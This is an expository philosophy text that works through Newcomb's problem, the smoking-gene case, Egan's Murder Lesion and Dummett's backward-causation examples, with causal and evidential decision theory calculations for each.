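Neal does not think that predictions from group statistics could ever be right 99.99% of the time, because some people's decisions depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To predict such decisions, the predictor would have to scan the player's brain and run a detailed simulation of her thoughts, in a simulated copy of the room, before she began to deliberate. This is far beyond present technology and may be impossible in principle, because quantum physics does not allow an unknown quantum state to be copied without disturbing it. Whether human decisions depend on such fine detail is an open question. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy, but Neal regards that as a different problem from the one about human beings.

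Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends only on how a system's internal states work together, not on what the system is made of. If functionalism is true, a good enough simulation is conscious, and a player cannot tell from her own experience whether she is the person or the simulation. Neal had already made this point in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006).

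Her causal position is then uncertain. If she is the real player, the box is already filled, and taking only the opaque box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her decision determines whether the predictor puts the million in the box, so one-boxing gains the real player $1,000,000. With a credence of one half in each, the causal expected utility of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by

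0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

Taking both boxes no longer dominates, and CDT recommends one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) arrive at the same figure in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* EDT recommends one box too, by a margin of 999,000 × R, where R is again the predictor's accuracy. When R is near 1, this is about twice CDT's margin, because EDT also counts what the player's choice indicates about the other version of her.

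The credence of one half could be much lower without changing the recommendation, because one-boxing has the higher causal expected utility whenever the player's credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. This matters for a player who only suspects that the predictor uses simulation, a case Neal sets aside. Cooper and colleagues show how to calculate the player's credence in a similar case. Their predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the player or fill the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. On one rule for dividing credence, the player splits her credence of one half that the predictor is simulating equally between being the simulation and being the real player, so her credence that she is the simulation is 1/4. On a rival rule, she counts a world with two versions of her twice, which raises that credence to 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing under both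 rules, with an expected advantage of about $249,000 under the first and about $333,000 under the second. A player who only suspects simulation should take one box if her credence that the predictor is simulating is above about 0.2% under the first rule, or 0.1% under the second.

The same treatment applies to doubts about functionalism. If simulations are not conscious, a player who is aware of her own thoughts knows she is real, and Neal would have her treat the simulation like any other statistical method and take both boxes. But if she has only 1% credence in functionalism, and so about 0.5% credence that she is the simulation, one-boxing is still better by about $4,000.

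The assumption about what the simulation wants is more open to challenge. The simulation will presumably cease to exist soon after it decides, and the money goes to someone else. If it cares only about its own fate, its choice affects nothing it values, so the player should choose as though she were real, and CDT recommends both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are nearly identical to the real player's and it is never sure that it is not her. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute and would have equal grounds for not caring about her own future self. But in Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it, players care only about the money they themselves receive, so the argument for one-boxing extends their self-interest to someone else. A small extension is enough, since a player with a credence of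 one half in being the simulation should take one box if, supposing she is the simulation, she would value a dollar for the real player at more than a thousandth of a dollar for herself.

Near-perfect prediction may not require a copy of the whole person. *notes on can you control the past* considers a predictor that does not fully simulate the player, and treats her decision algorithm as "a much smaller fragment" of her that exists in many more places than she does. Such a fragment might predict her choice without having any experience. Neal acknowledges that some simulations may be too accurate to count as group statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a player might identify even with a prediction that involves no literal simulation, since she believes it will match her action. If they are right, CDT might recommend one-boxing in many more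 cases than Neal allows. Their suggestion is hard to believe when the predictor has only looked up her height and education, because nothing in its records deliberates and it would make the same forecast for anyone else in her group.

### Several simulations

A predictor whose simulations are somewhat unreliable might run three and go by the majority. Suppose that the player can randomise, that she and all three simulations take one box with the same probability p, and that each of the four has the same credence of being any one of them. As a simulation, she affects the forecast only if the other two disagree with each other, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing under CDT is therefore

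(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

If p is 1, the other two simulations are certain to take one box, so her choice cannot change the majority and taking both boxes is better by $250. An agent who follows CDT therefore cannot settle on always taking one box. Neal finds that the two acts are equally good when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The same value of p maximises the real player's average winnings, at eight cents more than a million dollars. The gain is trivial, but Neal takes it to refute the idea that the real and simulated players are one person who necessarily makes one choice.

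Neal does not mention that the formula is also negative when p is below about 1 in 6,000. A player who is nearly certain that the other versions of her will take both boxes therefore has a causal reason to do the same, and if all four reason this way, the real player leaves with $1,000. With one simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing whatever the other version does, but with three, its recommendation depends on what the player expects the others to do.

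### What a perfect record shows

A player usually sees a predictor's record but not its method. Suppose she considers two possible methods, an ordinary one that is right 90% of the time and an extraordinary one that is right 99.9% of the time. She gives the extraordinary method a credence of 1 in 10,000, then learns that all 100 of the predictor's predictions were correct. The probability of this record is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905 with the extraordinary method and 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000266 with the ordinary one. The first is about 34,000 times the second, so by Bayes' rule her odds move from 9,999 to 1 against the extraordinary method to about 3.4 to 1 in its favour, a credence of about 77%.

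| Correct predictions in a row | Credence in the 99.9% method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 23 | 0.11% |
| 50 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 150 | 99.8% |

If the choice determines the contents under the extraordinary method, CDT's recommendation changes at the 23rd correct prediction, when the chooser's credence in that method passes one in a thousand. This happens long before she thinks the method likely.

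A single mistake among the 100 predictions would leave her credence at about 3%. The result also depends on her having considered no method of intermediate accuracy. If she had given a credence of 1% to an ordinary method that is right 97% of the time, a perfect record would have raised that credence to about 80%, and her credence in the extraordinary method to only 15%. Someone who thinks that good statistics could achieve 97% accuracy should therefore be slower than Neal to infer simulation from an impressive record, although 15% is still far above one in a thousand.

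The record doesn't help her decide what the extraordinary method is. The predictor might be using simulation, or cheating with an accomplice who adds or removes the million after the player has chosen. Or the choice might influence the earlier prediction. If each of these would be right 99.9% of the time, the record is equally probable under each, and her credence in each grows by the same factor. Suppose that cheating originally had 90% of her small credence in an extraordinary method, simulation nearly 10% and backward influence one part in 10,000. After 100 correct predictions, her credence should be about 70% in cheating, 8% in simulation and less than 0.01% in backward influence.

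Neal notes that Phyllis McKay discussed this situation in 2004. McKay asked whether a player facing a perfectly accurate predictor might reasonably conclude that her action influences what the predictor did. She decided that backward causation raises too many new problems and considered cheating instead. Wolpert and Benford point out that Nozick excluded backward causation when he set the problem, but a player in an actual game cannot rule it out by stipulation. If she comes to believe in cheating or backward causation, CDT recommends taking one box. Simulation leads to the same recommendation only if the assumptions about consciousness and concern hold.

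### Inspections that could tell the methods apart

Other people could investigate the method without telling the player what is in her box. They could photograph the contents before each choice and compare the photographs with what players later find. They could also take away the brain scanner, or ask some players to let a radioactive source decide for them after the predictor has closed the box.

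| | Group statistics | Simulation | Cheating after the choice | Backward influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken before the choice | Match | Match | Do not match, or accuracy falls | Match |
| A radioactive source decides | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Accuracy falls to about 50% | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high |
| No brain scanner | Little change, if the data come from questionnaires | Accuracy falls | No change | No change |

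Each method gives a different pattern of results. Choosing by a radioactive source is the most informative test, because neither statistics about people nor a simulation of a brain contains any information about when an atom will decay. In Nozick's version of the problem, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, so the test would work only if the predictor agreed to suspend that rule.

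In most versions of the story, then, the player does not know the predictor's method because nobody has checked. Two questions would remain even after all three inspections. If the inspections pointed to simulation, the player still could not find out whether she was the simulation herself, because a good simulation would include the same inspection reports. And if the photographs matched while accuracy stayed high with the radioactive source, that would not prove backward influence, since some earlier event might have fixed both the prediction and the moment of decay.

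## The smoking gene: a common cause that could be tested

In the smoking-gene case, a gene replaces the predictor, and researchers could test with ordinary experiments whether the gene works as the story says. The case goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1959 discussed the hypothesis that a genetic condition causes both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking does not cause the cancer. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, calls it "Fisher's Newcomb Problem" and points out that Fisher did not endorse the hypothesis. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but philosophers often ask what someone should do in a world where Fisher's hypothesis is true.

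### Fred's choice

In Cavalcanti's version, a man called Fred likes smoking, which adds 1 to his utility, but would much rather avoid cancer, which subtracts 100. The gene occurs in 20% of smokers and 2% of nonsmokers. Nearly everyone who has it develops lung cancer, and hardly anyone else does. Among people with the gene, smokers and nonsmokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people without it.

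| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | probability 0.2, utility −99 | probability 0.8, utility 1 |
| Do not smoke | probability 0.02, utility −100 | probability 0.98, utility 0 |

Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19 and abstaining is worth 0.02 × (−100) = −2, so Fred should abstain. Under CDT, he uses the same probability of cancer for both acts, because smoking has no effect on his genes. If p is his credence that he has the gene, smoking is worth 1 − 100p and abstaining is worth −100p. Smoking is better by 1 whatever p is, so he should smoke. Cavalcanti thinks most people find this the right answer, and that intuition favours CDT most strongly in medical cases like this one.

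But this Fred knows that the gene explains the correlation. In Stern's version, an oracle tells the agent so. Without an oracle, Fred might know only that 20% of smokers and 2% of nonsmokers get lung cancer, which would also be true if smoking caused cancer at those rates. Let c be his credence that it does, and suppose he gives the rest of his credence to the gene. If smoking causes the cancer, it is worse than abstaining by 17. If the gene does, smoking is better by 1. The advantage of smoking under CDT is therefore

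(1 − c) × 1 − c × 17 = 1 − 18c

This is negative once c exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. So even if Fred were 90% sure that the gene was responsible, he should not smoke according to CDT.

In terms of risk, the threshold is one percentage point. Cancer is 100 times as bad for Fred as smoking is good, so CDT recommends abstaining whenever he expects smoking to raise his chance of cancer by more than that. The same threshold applies if smoking and the gene both contribute. If smoking accounted for only 2 of the 18 percentage points between smokers' and nonsmokers' cancer rates, CDT would still recommend abstaining.

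EDT's values of −19 and −2 do not depend on c, because the statistics are the same under both hypotheses.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Researchers often draw causal hypotheses as graphs. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. Fred is considering two graphs:

Gene graph: smoking ← gene → cancer

Direct graph: smoking → cancer

The Causal Markov Condition connects a graph with probabilities. Under this assumption, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes. In the gene graph, smoking therefore carries no information about cancer among people who have the gene, or among people who lack it. The condition also implies that if two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they share a common cause. The condition is reasonable only for graphs that include every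 common cause of their variables. If the gene exists, a graph of only smoking and cancer would omit the explanation of their correlation.

A cause need not produce a correlation either. Stern describes a case in which smoking causes cancer, but a genetic condition both makes people smoke and protects them from cancer, and the two effects cancel exactly in the statistics. Suppose smoking adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. Carriers of the protective gene have a 5% risk if they don't smoke and 10% if they do, while for everyone else the risks are 15% and 20%. If three quarters of smokers and one quarter of nonsmokers are carriers, smokers and nonsmokers have the same cancer rate, 12.5%. With Fred's utilities, EDT now recommends smoking by a margin of 1, and CDT recommends abstaining by a margin of 4.

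One finds out what smoking does by intervening on it. An intervention, such as the coin toss in the coffee example, sets a variable to some value by means independent of the variable's usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(cancer | do(smoke)) for the probability of cancer when an intervention makes someone smoke. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019) explain in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* that one calculates this probability by deleting every arrow into smoking and keeping the rest of the graph.

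Suppose a quarter of the population smokes, so that 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 6.5% of people get lung cancer. In the gene graph, intervening on smoking deletes the arrow from the gene to smoking, which leaves smoking and cancer unconnected. The probability of cancer is then 6.5% whether the intervention makes someone smoke or abstain. In the direct graph, no arrow leads into smoking, so the probabilities are still 20% for someone made to smoke and 2% for someone made to abstain.

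Stern obtains CDT's recommendations by treating the agent's decision as an intervention. He points out that this is a further assumption about what a choice is and does not follow from the graph. The gene graph has an arrow from the gene to smoking, and the gene might act partly through Fred's deliberation. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that CDT and EDT share their basic principles of rational choice and disagree about whether a decision is an intervention, and Stern agrees with them.

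### Averaging over candidate graphs

Stern keeps Lewis's averaging, but each hypothesis is now a pair, consisting of a graph and a set of objective chances that fits it, and each act is an intervention:

U(a) = Σ C(K) × V(do(a), K)

Here K is a pair, C(K) is the agent's credence in it, and V(do(a), K) is the value of making oneself do a if K is correct. For Fred, with c = 0.5, the calculation gives:

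| | Gene graph | Direct graph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −5.5 | −19 | −12.25 |
| Do not smoke | −6.5 | −2 | −4.25 |

Abstaining is better by 8, as the formula 1 − 18c also implies.

Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues give a reason for averaging in this way. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as though maximising expected utility with some set of personal probabilities. One axiom is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues add the axiom that choosing an act is intervening on the true causal model, whichever model that is. They prove that a person who satisfies all the axioms behaves as though averaging over candidate models, weighted by credence. A defender of EDT can reject the added axiom, and so need not accept the theorem's conclusion. The theorem also doesn't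 determine what Fred's c should be.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose Fred is sure that his decision and his genes are causally unconnected, but is unsure of the chances. Either he has a 0.4 chance of having the gene and a 0.2 chance of deciding to smoke, or the chances are 0.6 and 0.8. He considers the two possibilities equally likely. His credence that he has the gene is then 0.5, but his credence that he has it given that he decides to smoke is 0.28/0.5 = 0.56, because deciding to smoke is evidence for the second pair of chances. Stern, who uses these figures, thinks this is good reasoning about evidence but a bad basis for choice. The players in Neal's Toronto case reason in the same way when they take their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

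Stern therefore objects to one of Pearl's formulas, which uses the agent's overall credence in each outcome given the intervention. If Fred first merged the two possibilities into a single set of probabilities, that formula would count his decision as evidence about his genes. Stern's formula avoids this because its weights, like Lewis's, do not depend on the act. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues also use fixed weights.

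### What a trial would be worth

Researchers could compare the two graphs in a randomised trial, tossing a coin to decide whether each volunteer smokes or abstains. With 100 people in each group, the direct graph predicts about 20 cancers among the smokers and 2 among the others, while the gene graph predicts six or seven in each group. A result of exactly 20 and 2 would be about 210,000 times as probable under the direct graph as under the gene graph, and Fred's credence in the gene graph would fall from one half to almost zero. A survey of people who chose for themselves whether to smoke could not distinguish the graphs, however large it was, because both predict the same survey result.

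If researchers can identify the gene, they can also test the gene graph without a trial by comparing smokers and nonsmokers who all carry it. If the graph is right, the two groups will get cancer equally often. If the smokers get cancer more often, smoking may be the cause, but a second common cause could also explain the difference. The trial is better because assigning people by coin toss removes the influence of every common cause, including ones nobody has thought of.

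Such a trial would be unethical and would take decades. An agent who faces the same choice many times can sometimes test the options by varying them, but Fred cannot do this by smoking on some days and not others, because he would have to wait years for the result and could not start again. These obstacles are only practical, because the two graphs predict different results, unlike some causal accounts of entangled particles.

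Suppose that Fred could learn the answer before choosing, and that c is 0.5. Without the answer he should abstain, which is worth −4.25. With it, he would smoke if the gene graph were correct and abstain if the direct graph were correct, which is worth

0.5 × (−5.5) + 0.5 × (−2) = −3.75

The answer is therefore worth 0.5, half of what smoking is worth to Fred. It has value only because it might show that he can smoke safely. At any c above 1/18, it is worth 1 − c. Below that threshold, Fred would smoke without the answer, so it is worth 17c because it might stop him. Its value is highest at the threshold, where it is worth 17/18.

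The trial has no value for an EDT agent who uses the population statistics, because EDT recommends abstaining under either graph. Here only CDT gives Fred a reason to investigate, whereas in Newcomb's problem only EDT gave the agent a reason to investigate the predictor's reliability.

### What Fred already knows about himself

EDT's figures treat Fred as a randomly chosen member of the population, but he knows what he wants. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that this knowledge removes the conflict between the theories. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument. On Eells's view, a common cause can influence a deliberate choice only through the person's beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of these, A the act and C the common cause. Then

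P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

and it follows that P(C | A, T) = P(C | T). Someone who already knows T learns nothing more about the common cause from the act.

Suppose the gene makes people crave cigarettes, and 40% of people with the craving have the gene. Fred notices that he has the craving, so his credence that he will get cancer is 0.4. If the gene influences his choice only through the craving, that credence is the same whether he smokes or abstains. EDT then values smoking at −39 and abstaining at −40, so it recommends smoking. This argument is known as the "tickle defence" of EDT, after an imaginary player in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in his little finger if and only if the million is in the box.

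The defence also changes what EDT recommends when Fred is unsure which graph is correct. If smoking causes cancer, people with the same craving still get cancer more often if they smoke. Provided smoking raises their risk by the same 18 points, EDT now recommends abstaining once c exceeds 1/18, as CDT does, and the trial has the same value under both theories.

The defence depends on Fred knowing his own beliefs and desires. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post on an online forum, presents a case designed to remove this knowledge. Half of a population of robots gain 10 from smoking and the other half lose 1. A hunter destroys every smoke-loving robot, whether or not it smokes, and a destroyed robot loses 100. The robots use their preferences to calculate what to do but can't observe them, so a robot can learn its type only from what it does. CDT recommends that the smoke-lovers smoke, since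 smoking does not attract the hunter.

Under EDT, the smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke. Every robot occasionally acts at random, and the other robots smoke only then. A commenter on the post calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, the smoke-lovers would smoke one and a half times as often as the others. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's credence that it is a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%. The extra 10% chance of destruction lowers its expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking.

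The post concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent, and another commenter used the same design against CDT. In the commenter's version, a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it and loses 90 otherwise, while a robot of the other type always loses 100. Only a smoke-lover would smoke, and the hunter will destroy every smoke-lover, so EDT correctly recommends that smoke-lovers smoke. With a prior credence of 0.5 that the hunter will destroy the robot, CDT values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and recommends against it. A third contributor thought CDT was right, because a robot with no access to its own preferences should not take the risk. These cases show that the tickle defence fails without self-knowledge, but not that CDT always handles such ignorance better.

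*Smoking Lesion Steelman* also argues that the original case is badly posed. The case assumes that people with the gene smoke more often, but in a population of EDT followers, no one would choose to smoke, with or without the gene. A follower of EDT should therefore ask whether statistics about people who decide in other ways apply to him. The question doesn't matter to a follower of CDT who is sure of the gene graph, since he smokes however likely he thinks it is that he has the gene.

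A gene might influence how someone reasons rather than what they want. Eells thought agents could reasonably treat this influence as negligible. Khan discusses a later version of the defence, by Simon Huttegger, in which the agent does not know her beliefs and desires at the start but learns them by deliberating. In Newcomb's problem, this deliberation leads an agent who follows EDT to take both boxes, whatever its details.

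Huttegger's method works less well in Death in Damascus, a case that Gibbard and Harper introduced. Death reliably predicts which city a traveller will be in and waits for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 units of utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Simple EDT recommends staying, because Death will probably be wherever she goes and staying avoids the penalty for fleeing. Under CDT, each city looks worse as soon as she expects to go there, and some causal theorists recommend randomising, with a slightly lower probability of fleeing than of staying. Khan shows that whether Huttegger's method leads EDT to the same answer depends on exactly how the agent's self-knowledge develops.

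### When the act is evidence about its own effects

Andy Egan used a similar example against CDT in 2007, called Murder Lesion, which Armendt (2019) quotes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. A certain brain lesion makes people more likely to attempt murder and also makes them miss. Mary does not expect to shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit him if she tried.

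Suppose her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 if she shoots and 0.2 if she does not, and that shooters miss if and only if they have it. If she is 10% confident that she will shoot, her overall credence in the lesion is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Shooting is then worth 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 10 = 4.8 under CDT, so CDT recommends it. But by the time she fires, her credence in the lesion will be 0.8, and she will value shooting at −6.

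Egan thinks it is obviously irrational for Mary to shoot. He blames CDT for "holding fixed our initial views about the likely causal structure of the world" when the act itself would give her reason to change those views. Fred's case does not raise this problem, because smoking adds 1 to his utility whether or not he has the gene. Mary's lesion determines what shooting would bring about, so her choice is evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, and which act is better depends on the hypothesis.

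In a similar example from Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he believes that only a psychopath would press it. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly supported Egan's view that Paul should not press.

Joyce replies that Mary should not act on her initial beliefs. On his view, as Armendt describes it, an agent must use all the free information that bears on a decision before making it, and deliberation supplies some of it. When Mary finds that she is inclined to shoot, she should become more confident that she has the lesion, which makes shooting less attractive. As she turns against shooting, she should become less confident that she has the lesion, which makes shooting more attractive again. With the figures above, this process can settle where she is 50% confident that she will shoot and 50% confident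 that she has the lesion. Both acts are then worth 0, and CDT allows her to pick either.

Armendt thinks a simpler reply is enough. Under CDT, Mary should use the beliefs she has when she acts, but Egan applies a recommendation based on her earlier beliefs to a later decision. Deliberation takes time and effort, so Mary may reasonably stop before her beliefs settle.

Neither reply makes it irrational for Mary to shoot. Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. If she decided not to shoot because she probably had the lesion, that decision would be evidence that she lacked it. The size of the stakes may also affect people's judgements. If missing cost Mary 100, shooting would be worth at most 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 at any point in her deliberation, so under CDT she should never shoot.

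Egan's own remedy is to suppose that Mary learns she is going to shoot, and to evaluate shooting using the credence she would then have that a shot would hit. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows that this turns CDT back into EDT. Given that Mary shoots, "if she shot, she would hit" is true exactly when she hits. So her credence in that conditional, given that she shoots, equals her credence that she hits, given that she shoots, which is what EDT uses. Fusco proves the same for Lewis's version of CDT, which uses chances. Egan's remedy would therefore recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, although he accepts that CDT is right to take both boxes. This fits Ahmed's (2010) conclusion in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case already exists against CDT.

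Joyce's proposal does not have this result, because the agent uses the same updated credence to evaluate both acts. Suppose Fred knows the gene graph is correct and becomes certain that he will smoke. His credence in the gene rises to 0.2, so smoking is worth −19, as it is under EDT. But abstaining is now worth −20 rather than −2, so he still has reason to smoke.

*Egan and Agents* proposes a revised form of EDT instead. Under this rule, if an agent can see that EDT's comparison would be misleading because some feature is correlated with her acts but causally independent of them, she should pretend that the feature is equally probable given each act. But to use the rule, she has to know which features are causally independent of her acts. Fred could apply it to his genes but not to his cancer, since he does not know whether smoking causes cancer.

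Fred cannot find out which graph is correct by deliberating either. Both graphs imply the same proportion of smokers, so noticing that he is inclined to smoke is equally probable under both and leaves c unchanged. Joyce's rule does not require him to wait for a trial, because it covers only free information. Armendt suggests that it is rational to seek more information when doing so has at least as high an expected utility as acting now. At c = 0.5, Fred should wait for the answer only if getting it would lower his utility by no more than 0.5.

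## Dummett's envelope: acting on a backward causal law

Fred does not know whether smoking causes cancer, but he can take for granted that causes come before their effects. In 1954 the philosopher Michael Dummett described a case that challenges this assumption. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope does not contain a bill. He keeps this up for several months, looks for an ordinary explanation and finds none. Dummett held that it would then be rational for him to say "Click!" to prevent the letter from being a bill, even though the sender posted it the day before.

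### A word that costs tuppence

Someone might object that the envelope either contains a bill already or does not, so saying the word is either fruitless or unnecessary. Dummett replied that the man claims saying "Click!" today prevents anyone from having sent a bill yesterday, not that it turns a bill into some other letter. If he says the word, he would have seen no bill had he looked beforehand, but it does not follow that a bill is equally likely whether or not he says it.

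Price and Liu add a cost of two pence for saying "Click!". The man is now two pence better off if he keeps quiet, whatever is in the envelope, so silence dominates. This makes the case a Newcomb-style problem in which saying the word corresponds to taking one box.

Suppose one envelope in five would contain a bill if he said nothing, and each bill is for £1 (240 pence in 1954). If saying the word prevents bills, it saves him 48 pence per envelope on average. Under CDT, he should therefore pay the 2 pence if his credence that it prevents them is above 2/48, or about 4%. Under EDT, he should pay as long as he expects the pattern to continue, whatever he believes about causes.

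In 1954 Dummett called the link between the word and the letter "quasi-causal" rather than causal, because he thought that a cause starts a process and its remote effects are later stages of that process, so no effect can come before its cause. On this account, the word has no causal influence on the letter, so a follower of CDT who accepts the account should save the tuppence. Dummett nevertheless thought it rational to say the word.

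### The dancing chief

Ten years later, in *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) dropped the "quasi" and wrote of backward causation. If saying "Click!" causes the letter not to be a bill, CDT now recommends paying, although the envelopes, the record and the cost are unchanged.

The 1964 paper also answers more fully the charge that such acts are pointless. Dummett compares the charge with a fallacious argument that was popular in London during the bombing. Either you are going to be killed in this raid or you are not. If you are, precautions will not save you; if you are not, you do not need them. Dummett locates the mistake in the second half. Perhaps there is a sense of "if" in which "you will not be killed" implies "you will not be killed even if you take no precautions". But in that sense, "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" may also be true, provided that you do take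 them, and the precautions may be what saves you.

Dummett then applies the same answer to the past. The young men of a tribe go on a lion hunt, travelling for two days, hunting for two and returning for two. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave. When visitors point out that the hunt is over by the fifth day, he replies that he has learned from experience to dance for all six. An earlier chief danced for only four days, with disastrous results, and on the two occasions when the present chief fell ill and stopped after four days, the men turned out to have behaved badly. If the visitors object that the men have already been brave or cowardly, he can answer, as the Londoner answers the fatalist, that they may have been brave because he was going to go on dancing.

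The student who saw no point in studying made the fatalist's mistake, and the dominance argument for keeping quiet is open to the same objection. The argument assumes that saying the word has no influence on the letter, so it cannot prove that.

### Looking first

Antony Flew and Max Black used the bilking argument to try to show that backward causation is incoherent. *Bilking the bilking argument* (Roache 2009) describes its first step. Someone waits until the earlier event, the supposed effect, has happened, and then prevents the later event, the supposed cause. Since the earlier event happened without the later one, the later one cannot have caused it.

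Dummett's envelope needs a slightly different test, because most letters are not bills, so staying silent after seeing one that isn't a bill proves nothing. The man holds each envelope up to the light and says "Click!" whenever he sees a bill. If he succeeds even once, the law has an exception. If he succeeds every time, the correlation disappears. If instead something always stops him, such as losing his voice or the telephone ringing, then the bill seems to control whether he speaks. That is ordinary forward causation, and saying the word was never in his power in the way he supposed.

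A backward law that is both reliable and useful therefore seems to require an agent who cannot look before acting. The same limit applies to Newcomb's problem. If one player in ten looked into the opaque box and then did the opposite of the prediction, no predictor could be right more than 90% of the time, however it worked.

Defenders of backward causation have several answers. One, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), is that an intervention rules out the later event as a cause only in the cases where someone intervenes, so later events of the same kind might still cause earlier ones in other cases. This would protect a law about unopened envelopes, but the word would then work only when the speaker did not know what was inside. Dummett considers letting the chief make a similar claim, that dancing works only when he does not know the outcome. Dummett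 admits that nobody could then dissuade the chief without attacking his whole system of causal beliefs, but he does not allow the claim, because such beliefs would be too unlike ours to teach us anything.

Another answer is that if the later event really causes the earlier one, attempts at bilking must fail. Their failure is less strange if people cannot control the process. This answer may defend backward causation in physics, but a process that people cannot control gives them no reason to act.

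Dummett prefers to let the chief take the test. The visitors ask him to dance after the observers have reported that the men were cowards. Sometimes he dances and the law has an exception, which need not trouble him if he believes only in a correlation. Sometimes an ordinary accident, such as a snakebite or an attack by a neighbouring tribe, prevents him from dancing. Sometimes he dances and later learns that the observers took bribes and lied. If exceptions are rare, accidents are no more common than usual and he keeps discovering false reports, he will start to treat his own dancing as a reason to distrust a bad report.

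By then he has given up a belief that most people never question. Dummett finds that nobody can consistently hold all three of the following:

- The act is correlated with the earlier event.
- The agent can perform the act or not, as he chooses.
- The agent can find out whether the earlier event happened independently of whether he intends to perform the act.

Most people would give up one of the first two. Dummett knows of no argument that would force someone to do that rather than give up the third.

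Hasan (2014) objects to interpreters who think Dummett's defence covers only agents ignorant of the past event. The example of the chief supports Hasan's objection, since the chief ends up willing to dance even after a bad report. *The impossibility of backwards causation* draws on debates about special relativity to argue that Dummett's conditions actually support the view that no agent can bring about the past.

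Dummett shows that the chief's position is consistent, but only a very odd run of events would make it reasonable. The man with the envelopes would have to find repeatedly that what looked like a bill through the paper was something else, especially when he had said "Click!". As far as anyone knows, this does not happen, so a man who can look should expect the bilking to succeed.

### The well-informed adviser

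In 1974 the philosopher George Schlesinger imagined a well-wisher much like the informed friend who always signals "take both". Cavalcanti replied that a Newcomb-style problem exists only while the chooser lacks the decisive information, which such a signal does not supply. Cavalcanti extends this to computer programs, arguing that a program with access to all the relevant parts of its own algorithm could work out what a predictor had forecast, and so could not face a Newcomb-style problem.

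Schlesinger later used a similar figure, a perfect judge who inspects the boxes before the player chooses, to argue that backward causation is impossible. If the judge tells the player about the million, the player takes both boxes and bilks the prediction. Schlesinger thought the same conclusion followed even if the judge kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this step because a silent judge does not influence what the player does.

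The adviser also does not help settle whether backward influence exists. An adviser who sees the million reasons that the player will get it whichever act she chooses. That would be false if her choice influenced the contents, because the adviser would have seen an empty box if the player had been going to take both. So a follower of CDT who gives some credence to backward influence has no reason to lower that credence on learning that an adviser has looked inside.

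### How little credence is enough

The earlier threshold of one in a thousand assumed that if the choice affects the contents, it does so without fail. Suppose instead that it brings about the matching contents with probability R. If this backward hypothesis is true, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × R and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000, so one-boxing is better by (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000. If the hypothesis is false and the choice has no influence, one-boxing is worse by 1,000. For an agent whose credence in the hypothesis is c, the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

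c × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

and one-boxing is better if

c > 1,000 / ((2R − 1) × 1,000,000)

| Reliability R | Credence above which CDT recommends one box |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.00125 |
| 0.99 | 0.00102 |
| 1 | 0.001 |

When the reliability R is 0.9, a credence of 1 in 800 in backward influence is enough to justify taking only one box. The required credence rises to 1 as R falls to 0.5005, where EDT is also indifferent between the acts. If R is lower still, even an agent certain of backward influence should take both boxes.

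An agent might also give some credence d to an opposite law, on which taking one box tends to empty it and taking both tends to fill it. If that law is equally strong, one-boxing loses as much under it as it gains under the first. The advantage of one-boxing becomes

(c − d) × (2R − 1) × 1,000,000 − 1,000

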